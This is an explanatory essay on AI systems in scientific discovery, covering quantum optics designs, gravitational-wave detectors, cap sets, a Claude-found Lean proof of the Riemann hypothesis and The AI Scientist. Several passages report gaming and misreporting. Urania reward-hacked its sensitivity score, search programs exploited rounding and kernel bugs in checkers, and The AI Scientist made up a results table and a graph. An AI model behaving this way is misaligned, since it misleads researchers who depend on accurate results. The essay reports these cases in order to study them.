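Krenn had set the crystals to produce pairs with three-dimensional entanglement. Three possibilities for one pair and three for the other make nine combinations, so he assumed that no arrangement could exceed nine dimensions. When he came back after a week, Melvin had found a state with ten.

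The limit of nine assumes that each crystal makes one pair, but occasionally one crystal makes two pairs and the other makes none. In Melvin's design, four photons could therefore arrive at the detectors in three ways, with one pair from each crystal, both pairs from the first, or both from the second. The final measurement cannot distinguish these cases, so all three combine into a single quantum state. The cases in which one crystal makes both pairs add combinations that the other case lacks. The photons' origin became another property that could be entangled, alongside their twist.

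These double pairs are usually a nuisance. In 50 of the 51 experiments in the 2015 paper, one path from the crystals never mixes with the others, which stops double pairs from affecting the result.

After discussing it for a few days with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn realised that Melvin had rediscovered an effect from a 1991 experiment by Leonard Mandel's group. Mandel's team lined up two crystals so that a photon from either one would leave along the same path. Nobody could tell from that photon which crystal had made it, so its partner was in a combination of two places. Krenn had not known about this work, and nobody had connected it with making complex entangled states.

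The team still had to separate the useful idea from the rest of the design. In *Entanglement by Path Identity*, Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016) describe rerunning the search with fewer parts to do this. They allowed several crystals with overlapping paths but removed the beam splitters, and Melvin still found complex entangled states. They then restricted the search to two polarisations (the direction in which a light wave vibrates), and it succeeded again. That version was simple enough for them to see the principle. Their method resembles the ablation studies that Rahimi recommended for machine learning.

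### What the explanation made possible

The simplest version uses four crystals and four paths, a, b, c and d. Crystal 1 sends a pair of horizontally polarised photons along a and c, and crystal 2 sends another such pair along b and d. Crystal 3 sends a vertically polarised pair along a and b, and crystal 4 does the same along c and d. The laser is weak enough that the crystals rarely make more than two pairs at once, and the physicists count only events in which one photon arrives on each path.

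Crystals 1 and 2 together fill all four paths, and so do crystals 3 and 4. Any other combination sends two photons down one path and leaves another empty. For instance, crystals 1 and 3 both send a photon along path a, and neither sends one along path d. The four photons in a counted event are therefore all horizontal or all vertical. Since there is no way to tell which crystals made them, they are entangled, even though none of the crystals has to produce entangled photons by itself.

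With this explanation, the physicists could also predict the effects of building the experiment imperfectly. Suppose poor alignment loses one photon in ten on each path between the first two crystals and the last two. The chance that all four horizontal photons arrive falls to 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, while the vertical photons are unaffected. The state becomes unbalanced but remains entangled, and the physicists can restore the balance by weakening the laser before crystals 3 and 4.

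Krenn then counted the ways to combine one, two, three and four sources of photon pairs, and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. He looked up these numbers in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and found that they also appear in graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. An experiment can be drawn as a graph, with each path as a point and each crystal as a line between two points. A counted event is then a set of lines that touches every point exactly once, which mathematicians call a perfect matching. The graph of the four-crystal experiment is a square, and its two perfect matchings are the two pairs of opposite sides.

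The graph can also expose mistakes. The 2016 paper proposes a larger version with six photons and 15 crystals, and lists five sets of three crystals that fill all six paths. But a graph with six points and a line between every pair has 15 perfect matchings, because the first point has five possible partners, the next free point has three, and the last two must pair up. The other ten sets would add unwanted combinations to the state unless something removed them.

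*Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019) reports a laboratory demonstration of the principle. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that several groups have since observed effects that people predicted using the graphs.

Graphs also made the results of the next search program, Theseus, easier to understand. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Quantum Technologies* (2022) explains that a graph with coloured lines of different weights can represent any quantum optics experiment, so a program can adjust the weights smoothly instead of trying parts at random. Krenn's group used this representation in Theseus, which deletes lines until only the necessary ones remain. Scientific American reported that the researchers needed days or weeks to understand Melvin's results but could understand those of Theseus almost immediately.

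Experts can still misjudge an unfamiliar design. A later program, PyTheus, searched for a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted. Zeilinger and colleagues had first shown how to do this in 1993. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, PyTheus's design looked nothing like Zeilinger's, and Krenn was "convinced that it must be wrong". The design was simpler than Zeilinger's, and a separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work. In December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built it and that it worked.

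### Gravitational-wave detectors

Krenn later used the same general approach on a much larger instrument, the gravitational-wave detector. Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time from events such as colliding black holes. The American observatory LIGO detects them with laser light that bounces along two perpendicular arms, each 4 kilometres long. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton.

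Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for more sensitive detector layouts. Just ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million layouts, each with its own lengths, reflectivities and other settings. To avoid trying layouts one by one, the team simulated a grid in which every cell has a beam splitter surrounded by mirrors. Setting a mirror to let all the light through effectively removes it, so a program can change the layout by adjusting numbers. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and a five-by-five grid has up to 463.

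The program, Urania, ran 1,000 searches in parallel. Each search repeatedly changed the numbers in the direction that improved the score, and other routines removed parts that made little difference. The work took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or roughly 170 years on a single processor.

The researchers compared the new designs with Voyager, a proposed successor to the current LIGO detectors. They first tuned Voyager's settings for each target, so a new design could outperform it only by having a better layout. Urania found more than 50 designs that outperformed Voyager in simulation. The table gives the largest improvement in sensitivity for each target.

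| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain over tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
| Exploding stars | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Neutron stars just after they merge | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

These peak figures can be misleading, because the best design for exploding stars is only 1.6 times as sensitive on average across its range. But even a modest gain is valuable. A detector twice as sensitive can detect the same event from twice as far away, so it covers eight times the volume of space. A gain of 1.6 therefore means about four times as many detectable explosions. For merged neutron stars, the average gain is 4.1, which means nearly 70 times as many events.

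To prevent reward hacking, the team also calculated sensitivity at 100 frequencies within each range. When they used fewer, Urania produced designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly at the tested frequencies. Such a detector would be nearly useless for real signals, which spread over many frequencies. A simple further test would be to check the finished designs at frequencies not used in the scoring.

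### How much of the designs physicists understand

The researchers simplified three designs by hand and worked out their main principles. All three feed laser light into the arms in an unusual way. LIGO splits one beam at the corner of the L, while the new general-purpose design has a separate laser for each arm. These two lasers need 36 watts each, compared with 152 watts for Voyager's single laser.

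The design for observing exploding stars also sends the light through a 17-metre cavity between two mirrors. Light pushes on a mirror when it reflects, and these mirrors weigh only 10 grams each, so they move enough to change the path of the light that follows. By comparing the design with a simulation in which the mirrors were infinitely heavy and light could not move them, the researchers found that this push amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding only a little noise. Physicists already knew of a simpler form of this effect, called an optical spring.

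Rana Adhikari of the California Institute of Technology, who led the team that optimised LIGO in the mid-2000s, told Quanta Magazine that it took months to understand one design, which had an extra 3-kilometre ring between the main instrument and the detector. The team concluded that the ring probably used an untried theory for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive all along if its builders had known of the program's ideas. By the same cube rule, it would have covered a third to a half more volume of space.

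Other accounts are less optimistic. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, write that after half a year of analysis the team could calculate what the designs would do but "failed to understand why they worked". The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events in the universe* reports that many of the tricks are still "completely alien" to the researchers. These statements are consistent with the 2023 paper if the team understands the main mechanisms in a few simplified designs but cannot explain in general why so many unfamiliar layouts do well. The hand-simplified design for merged neutron stars is only half as sensitive as Urania's original, so the explanation may leave out part of what made the original good.

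Melvin's results were easier to interpret than Urania's because Melvin chose among separate parts and the resulting quantum states usually had only a few terms, with simple fractions as probabilities (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020, *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments*). Urania's designs depend on exact lengths, masses and reflectivities as well as on the layout, so a drawing of the parts leaves out much of what makes them work.

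### From simulation to a working detector

Nobody has built any of Urania's designs, according to *Generative Optical Design*, a Caltech Experimental Gravity page from Adhikari's research group. The group suggests testing the main physics of one design in a 40-metre laboratory at Caltech. The 2023 paper says most of the designs would not require extreme changes to LIGO's existing sites, but several engineering problems remain.

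Urania's main score left out the noise produced when heat makes a mirror's coating jitter. This noise was at first unacceptably high in the three simplified designs, so the researchers repeated the optimisation with cavities at least 5 metres long instead of 10 centimetres. A longer cavity allows a wider beam, which averages the jitter over more of the mirror. The general-purpose design would still need better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

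Caltech Experimental Gravity estimates that builders would also have to control the reflectivity of some beam splitters to about 0.1 per cent, although operators could correct many other errors by adjusting the lasers. Keeping two lasers in step may be too hard with current technology, so the researchers suggest splitting one laser near the corner instead. They also want to include manufacturing errors in a future score, much as Thompson planned to evolve circuits on several chips at once.

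The simulations mostly leave out other problems, such as vibrations in the mirrors' suspensions and the difficulty of keeping everything aligned. In a follow-up, *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate the slow simulator so searches could run faster. As with the wireless chips, researchers would still have to check the best designs in the full simulator.

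A faulty detector probably wouldn't hurt anyone, but it could waste a lot of time and money. LIGO's construction began in 1994, and the observatory detected its first gravitational wave in 2015, after a four-year shutdown for improvements. If nobody knows which parts of a design matter, the only convincing test is to build most of it. Explaining how the design works reduces the risk because physicists can then build and test one trick by itself. For example, they could try the 10-gram mirrors on a laboratory bench.

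### Whether science needs the explanation

Anyone with the simulator can check a detector's predicted sensitivity without knowing why the design works, just as a proof assistant can check a proof before anyone understands it. Physicists disagree about whether such a check is enough when no one understands the design.

Shalyt and colleagues argued in July 2026 that the most prominent AI work has moved in the opposite direction from physics. In their account, physics advanced roughly from predicting patterns, as ancient astronomers did with eclipses, to finding equations, as Kepler did for the planets, and then to principle-based theories such as relativity. Early AI programs searched for equations, while the best-known recent systems predict accurately without giving any. A system that only turns inputs into outputs has no stated assumptions for a critic to attack. When it fails, engineers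 can retrain it, but the failure doesn't refute an idea and so doesn't lead to a better one.

One classification divides discoveries into new solutions or devices, new equations, and new mathematical frameworks, and it includes no example of AI producing a framework. Urania's detectors are new devices. The link between optics and graphs is closer to a new framework, at least for one small field, but people made it after a program's result had surprised them. If Krenn had accepted the ten-dimensional design without asking how it exceeded nine dimensions, he would have had one useful experiment and might never have found the link.

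Shalyt and colleagues also give some reasons for the opposite view, that waiting for explanations people can follow could hold science back. AI agents that work together can drift from ordinary language into codes of their own, and some language models now do part of their reasoning in numbers instead of words. Shalyt and colleagues respond that people would still need a way to recognise a discovery, and that physics would still need explicit theories that experiments can refute.

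The detectors give little reason to worry about delay. Half a year of analysis is short compared with the two decades between the start of LIGO's construction and its first detection, and physicists can study a design while others prepare a prototype. Delay would be a more serious concern in a field where machines produced useful results every day that people could use immediately.

Malone (2026), in the Physics World feature *AI's black box problem*, asks what happens if AI produces answers that people "can't – or don't – understand". These two cases call for different responses. So far, the detectors are evidence only that people don't yet understand some designs. A small team has studied a few of them for some months, and the researchers have published the whole collection so that others can try to understand them.

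Krenn and the philosopher Champion want researchers to be able to test for understanding. In an essay in Daedalus, they pose ten questions about curiosity, creativity, the role left for people and other subjects, for a future in which artificial scientists work independently. For understanding, they start from a definition by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks: scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. Krenn's group passes this test for the four-crystal experiment, since anyone who knows the rule can look at the square and see which photons will be entangled, but physicists still have to run the simulator for most of the detectors.

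The essay proposes a "Teacher AI" to explain machine discoveries to people. Krenn and Champion point out that people learn from one another through conversation, without examining one another's brains, and they doubt that looking inside an AI system is the best way to learn what it has found. A Teacher AI would answer questions, draw diagrams, apply the same idea to new examples and set exercises. They had seen no practical effort to build one for science.

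The teacher's explanation could be persuasive but wrong, as Claude's schoolbook account of its own addition was. Exercises would help if the simulator marked the answers. For example, a student who had studied the design for exploding stars could be asked to predict, before running the simulator, how the signal would change if the mirrors weighed 20 grams instead of 10. If students who believed the explanation kept getting such questions wrong, the explanation might well be wrong.

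## Programs and proofs that machines found in mathematics

A computer can check many mathematical results exactly, whoever or whatever produced them, whereas a physicist who accepts a detector design because it did well in a simulation has to trust the simulator. AI systems have therefore had unusual freedom to search in mathematics. Some of the results they have found are short enough to read and have taught people something, while others are certainly correct but nobody can explain them yet.

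### A puzzle about points on a grid

The cap set problem is to find the largest number of points someone can mark on a grid without marking three in a line. The grid is three points wide in every direction, and a line that runs off one edge continues from the opposite edge. In two dimensions there are nine points, from (0,0) to (2,2). Three different points are in a line when their first coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 and so do their second coordinates. For example, (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0) form a line, although they don't look like one on paper.

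Marking (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) is safe, and each of the other five points would complete a line with two of these four. No safe arrangement has more than four points. A row can hold at most two marked points, so five would have to fall into rows of two, two and one. Besides its row, the lone point lies on three lines, which together cover all six points in the other rows. Four of those six are marked, so at least one of the three lines contains two of them and, with the lone point, has three marked points.

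The maximum is 9 points in three dimensions and 20 in four. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points and nobody knows the maximum. Until 2023 the largest known set had 496 points.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that found a set of 512 points. The researchers wrote a program that visits the points in order of priority and marks each one unless it would complete a line. They left FunSearch to write the function that sets the priorities. FunSearch gave a language model two earlier versions of this function, with the better one last, and prompted it for another. It then ran the program with the new function and scored it by the number of points marked. FunSearch saved the functions that worked in a database and used mostly high-scoring ones in later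 prompts. As with Liu's Shellsort gaps, a bad candidate could make the result worse but not invalid.

Anyone can check that no three of the 512 points lie on a line without knowing where the points came from. They form 130,816 pairs, and for each pair a computer works out the third point on the line and confirms that it is not one of the 512.

Because FunSearch searched for short programs instead of lists of points, people could also look for patterns in its answers. One program built a related object, a collection of vectors with 12 coordinates that mathematicians use to construct cap sets in very high dimensions. The researchers noticed a symmetry that nobody had told FunSearch to look for. The coordinates fell into four groups of three, and rotating the three coordinates within any group turned each vector in the collection into another vector in the collection.

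The researchers then searched only for collections with the same kind of symmetry. Each vector and its rotated copies had to go in or stay out together, up to 81 at a time in the 12-coordinate case, which left far fewer possibilities to try. This let them handle 15 and then 24 coordinates. The largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ for some number C, and the work raised the proven minimum for C from 2.2180 to 2.2202. In 1,000 dimensions, that increase makes the guaranteed set about 2.7 times as large. Mathematicians also know that C is at most 2.756.

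AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, can rewrite whole programs instead of just one function. In November 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and three co-authors reported trying it on 67 problems. It improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36, and fell short on the other eight. The improvements are stronger evidence than the matches, because the language model may have seen some of the matching solutions in training. The team also had to write its checking programs carefully, because a search will exploit their rounding errors if that raises its score.

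Most of these results are constructions, which give a lower bound on the maximum, but mathematicians also want an upper bound. A set of 512 points proves that the maximum is at least 512, but no number of failed searches can prove that 513 is impossible. That proof requires an argument that covers every arrangement, like the one about rows in two dimensions.

### The Riemann hypothesis

AI systems now produce such arguments too. The most famous concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and stated in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives an easier version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime. The hypothesis is that the actual number of primes up to n differs from the expected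 number by at most about √n, multiplied by a slowly growing factor. For n equal to a million, the expected number is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498, a difference of 129, while √n is 1,000.

Aaronson notes that AI had proved a weaker version earlier in 2026. It allows an error of about n to the power 7/8, which is a billion times as large as √n when n is 10²⁴.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which concerns primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

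*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the four-page note in which Alpöge announced the result. The argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler related problem. Stepanov's method bounds the number of points in a set by finding a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree D that isn't zero everywhere has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, then N is at most D/m. For example, x²(x − 1)² has degree 4 and double zeros at 0 and 1, and it can't have a third double zero because 4/2 = 2.

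Repeated zeros are easy to define for polynomials, because the slope is also zero there. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude suggested imitating repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. To study primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this one-line suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

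Alpöge chose the goal and the starting ideas, and Claude had a great deal of freedom after that. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have solved the hypothesis alone, because Alpöge guided the work over several months. According to Anthropic, Claude failed to settle the hypothesis in an earlier attempt but produced a different new result that nobody had asked for.

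The proof came without a readable paper. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, in 175,187 files. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that volunteers found roughly 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code, but no comments. Alpöge had also drafted a prose version with Claude, but chose not to publish it because it was so long.

### Four questions about a proof in Lean

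Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained how to judge AI-generated Lean code. His post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), appeared on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean. Buzzard poses four questions, and people have since answered all of them for the Riemann proof.

The first question is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The main theorem can also be missing from the code. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of these, the code didn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had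 not promised that it would. This question was unusually easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement was already in Mathlib, a shared library that specialists check closely, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write it.

Buzzard then asks whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Compiling can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine an earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people have compiled the Riemann code.

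The remaining questions are whether the code proves the intended theorem and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. To answer the first, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. This rules out a proof that redefines a term to make the theorem easy.

Lean depends on its kernel, a small program that checks every logical step. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that a simple rule for halving or tripling numbers always leads to 1. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Lean users guard against such mistakes by running a second, independently written kernel. But a week-old version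 of nanoda, the main alternative, also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug.

This shows a limit to how well independent checkers protect against errors. Unrelated faults seldom coincide by chance, but a search for proofs that both checkers accept can find the rare invalid one that gets past both. In the Collatz file, the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected was exactly where nanoda would let it through.

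Lean's developers responded with a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under close human supervision. Claude has therefore helped build a tool that checks Claude's work, but nobody has to take con-leche's reliability on trust, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof and people can run several kernels that have no connection with Claude.

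Breitner, who supervised the work, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. This is reassuring, but it is a poor reason to trust future systems that face a harder search and get the same reward for any proof Lean accepts.

The checks on the Riemann proof finished quickly. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, and that nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 declarations they depend on. Rubinstein and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, both used Claude Code to run their checks, but they published the details so that others could repeat them. One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence"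 in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and said that it met all four of Buzzard's criteria.

On the day Alpöge announced the proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the same theorem that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that within about eight hours several readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft. Specialists could rely on Alpöge's proof even though they couldn't read it, but they couldn't rely on Masullo's readable argument.

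### What people can do with a proof they can't explain

A theorem is useful as soon as it is proved. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only the versions Alpöge and Claude proved no longer depend on an assumption.

One example concerns the sum of a number's divisors. In the 1980s Guy Robin showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on this sum for every n above 5,040:

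sum of divisors of n < 1.781 × n × ln(ln n)

The divisors of 5,040 add up to 19,344, which is over its limit of about 19,237. Those of 10,080 add up to 39,312, just under its limit of about 39,878. Maier reports that volunteers combined the new proof with an existing formal version of Robin's argument, and Lean's tools accepted the result. Mathematicians now know that 5,040 is the largest number whose divisors add up to more than its limit, though nobody can yet follow all of the reasoning.

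The generalised version also settles a question about testing for primes. Gary Miller's 1976 test checks a number n against a series of smaller numbers. Eric Bach later showed that, if the generalised hypothesis holds, every n that isn't prime fails for at least one number below 2(ln n)². For a 100-digit number, that means about 106,000 trials at most. Before November, passing them all proved that n was prime only on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. The practical difference is small, since programmers mostly use faster randomised tests and mathematicians have had another guaranteed method since 2002.

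An unexplained proof is less useful to people who want to prove something new. Maier notes that the result covers only Dirichlet L-functions, although mathematicians expect the same to hold for much broader families. Alpöge expects the method to extend further. A reader who understood why it worked could judge how far, much as the AlphaDev team could tell where else their shortcut would apply. Marcus similarly complains that nobody has yet drawn any general lessons about mathematics from the proof. That was fair two days after the release, but it was too early to tell what people would find in a year.

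Tao (2026) had already described a less obvious risk in early September, using the example of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Tao wrote that the answer would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers already know from experience what their simulations can do. He valued the problem for the ideas people would develop while trying to solve it, and feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

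Five days later OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, describe the dispute that followed over how to divide credit between people and machines. OpenAI had published both a written argument and a Lean proof, but according to Torres's summary, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen shows that the two do not correspond. Lean can therefore verify the theorem without verifying the written argument, so a student who learns that argument may be learning something that nobody has checked.

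In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to prove that a fluid can also blow up when no outside force acts on it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks this proof and two other new results by how well people have digested them. A proof for the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction, is the most digested and fully readable. The Navier–Stokes proof comes second because its strategy is clear but its text needs more work, and the Riemann proof comes last.

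A reader can learn a lot about the Navier–Stokes proof from an outline of its strategy. The proof starts from a flow that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller sizes. Suppose the pattern halves in size at each stage, though the real proof may use another ratio. Under these equations, it then moves twice as fast, so each stage takes a quarter as long as the one before. If the first stage takes one second, the infinitely many stages together take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3 seconds, and the speed grows without limit within that time. A computer finds a flow that almost behaves this way, and a further argument proves that an exact one exists close by. Experts had expected some such approach to work, so the result fits what they already know.

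Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves", which will probably take years. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes changing what earns academic credit. Proving a theorem used to be a reasonable sign that someone had advanced human understanding, but it no longer is when a machine can produce the proof alone. Sanderson would give a compelling new explanation the kind of credit universities have given to proofs of open problems. This addresses Tao's worry directly, because a young mathematician would still have something to gain from working on a solved problem.

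### How fast understanding catches up

The Riemann proof became much shorter within a week. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a new Lean proof of the same five theorems. Rubinstein reports that it has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. The readable edition is probably the fairer comparison, and it is less than a fiftieth of the original's 17 million lines. The compact edition passed every check the next day, including those by six kernels. Alpöge had predicted that the argument would shrink dramatically, so the original length reflected how Claude had found the proof more than how difficult the theorem was.

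A shorter formal proof is still not an explanation. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI models. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality, but that inequality rests on 13 hypotheses that the guide doesn't yet prove. Lean's check of the original proof doesn't automatically apply to the guide, for the same reason that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't certify the written one. Someone will have to confirm that each hypothesis matches a step in the code.

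Bad writing can slow readers down as much as difficult ideas. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well computers can find approximate solutions to many problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help, but an OpenAI model gave her a reasonable statement of one key step by assembling claims scattered through the text. The model's role was close to that of the Teacher AI that Krenn and Champion want for physics. It carries the same risk of a persuasive but mistaken explanation, although here a reader can ask for a Lean proof of the step.

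### Why a reactor or a clinic is different

Mathematics is the strongest case for letting AI systems explore freely. Lean checks a proof the same way however it was found, so Claude could try a thousand-link chain of theta lifts without first persuading anyone that it was sensible. Outsiders also didn't have to trust Anthropic, which had gone public the day before Alpöge's announcement. They only needed to understand the statement of the theorem, which is far shorter than the proof. Distribution shift also can't affect a theorem about all whole numbers, because the proof covers every one of them.

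Mistakes also do little harm. Buzzard mentions that a sign error led OpenAI to retract three of its October papers, none of which had Lean code. Some readers lost time, but nobody was hurt.

Some dangers remain even in mathematics. Lean code runs on the checker's computer, and AI-generated code could in theory delete files, so Buzzard opened the Fermat proof inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine. A correct answer may also be a sign of danger. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, who argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. This is an objection to developing such powerful systems at all, and checking their proofs doesn't answer it.

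The example of mathematics is hard to apply to physical machines because a proof can only be about a mathematical description, which engineers have to write themselves. Suppose DeepMind had produced a Lean proof that its early plasma controller would always keep the simulated plasma in place. The proof could have been valid, and the controller would still have strained the Swiss tokamak, because the simulator left out the supports that hold the coils. The physicists would first have needed to add the forces on those supports to the description, and a team that knew to do so could also have put them in the reward.

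The pneumonia network shows the same difficulty in medicine. Its developers might have proved that it reproduced the pattern of deaths in the hospital records exactly, but many of the asthma patients in those records had gone straight to intensive care. There is no formal statement of what would happen to a particular patient who went home instead, so a proof assistant has nothing to check. Doctors have to find out from trials, which give uncertain results and can kill people when they fail.

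Engineers can still use proofs for the mathematical parts of a system. They could prove, for example, that a tokamak's cut-off program always sends a shutdown command when a reading passes a set limit. But this proof would not guarantee that the tokamak shuts down when it should. De Moura warns that con-leche might give a wrong answer despite its proof, because the compiler that turns it into a working program could contain a bug. The developers reduced this risk by translating con-leche into another programming language and running both versions. A tokamak's operators would also need a working sensor and a correctly chosen limit.

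## AI agents that choose their own questions and methods

Alpöge chose the problem, the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude looked for a proof. Some AI agents also choose the problem, then run the experiments and write up the results. In 2024, researchers at the company Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia introduced the best-documented example, The AI Scientist. It studies machine learning, because experiments in that field can run entirely on a computer.

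### How The AI Scientist writes a paper

In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) built an agent from existing language models. They gave it a small working program, such as one that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare, and let it take the research in any direction from there.

The agent begins by listing ideas. For each one, it writes a plan and rates how interesting, novel and feasible the idea is. It searches a database of published papers and discards ideas that are too close to earlier work. Then it edits the program to carry out the plan, runs up to five experiments and takes notes after each. If an experiment crashes or runs out of time, the agent gets the error message and up to four more attempts. Finally, it writes the paper section by section and looks up references. A language model acting as a reviewer then scores the paper.

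The finished paper and its score can go into an archive that influences the next ideas, so the process could in principle continue forever. Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, hopes for communities of such agents that build on earlier discoveries as human scientists do (University of British Columbia, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, 2026).

With Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best of the four language models the team tried, the agent proposed 154 ideas on three topics and turned 83 of them into complete papers. A paper cost less than $15 to produce. On a scale where 6 means "weak accept", the papers' average scores for the three topics were between 3.4 and 4.1.

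Some of the papers contained errors that a reader could easily miss. An early version of the agent had instructions to always include a certain kind of results table, and it sometimes made up the whole table when it had not run the experiments. A few of its language models appeared to predict text unusually well because the agent's changes gave them access to part of the text they were supposed to predict. Lu and colleagues advised treating the papers as hints about what to study.

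At least one of the agent's hints was good. The agent proposed studying grokking, the delayed improvement that Nanda and colleagues saw in their adding network, by measuring how short a description of the network could be. It measured this crudely, by counting the weights above a certain size, and it made up one of the graphs. Dharna and colleagues report that, months later, human researchers independently published a deeper and better study of effectively the same idea.

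### What peer review showed

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that writes its own starting program. It tries many variations of an experiment in parallel, and a language model picks the most promising ones to develop further. People still choose the general topic.

With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three AI-generated papers to a 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated but not which. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which was enough for acceptance, but the team withdrew it, as it had planned from the start.

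This was a modest success. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. If three papers each had an independent 70 per cent chance, there would be a 97 per cent chance of at least one acceptance, and about two would be accepted on average. The agent could write an acceptable workshop paper without human edits, but it still needed people to pick the best outputs at each stage. They also checked that the code carried out the idea.

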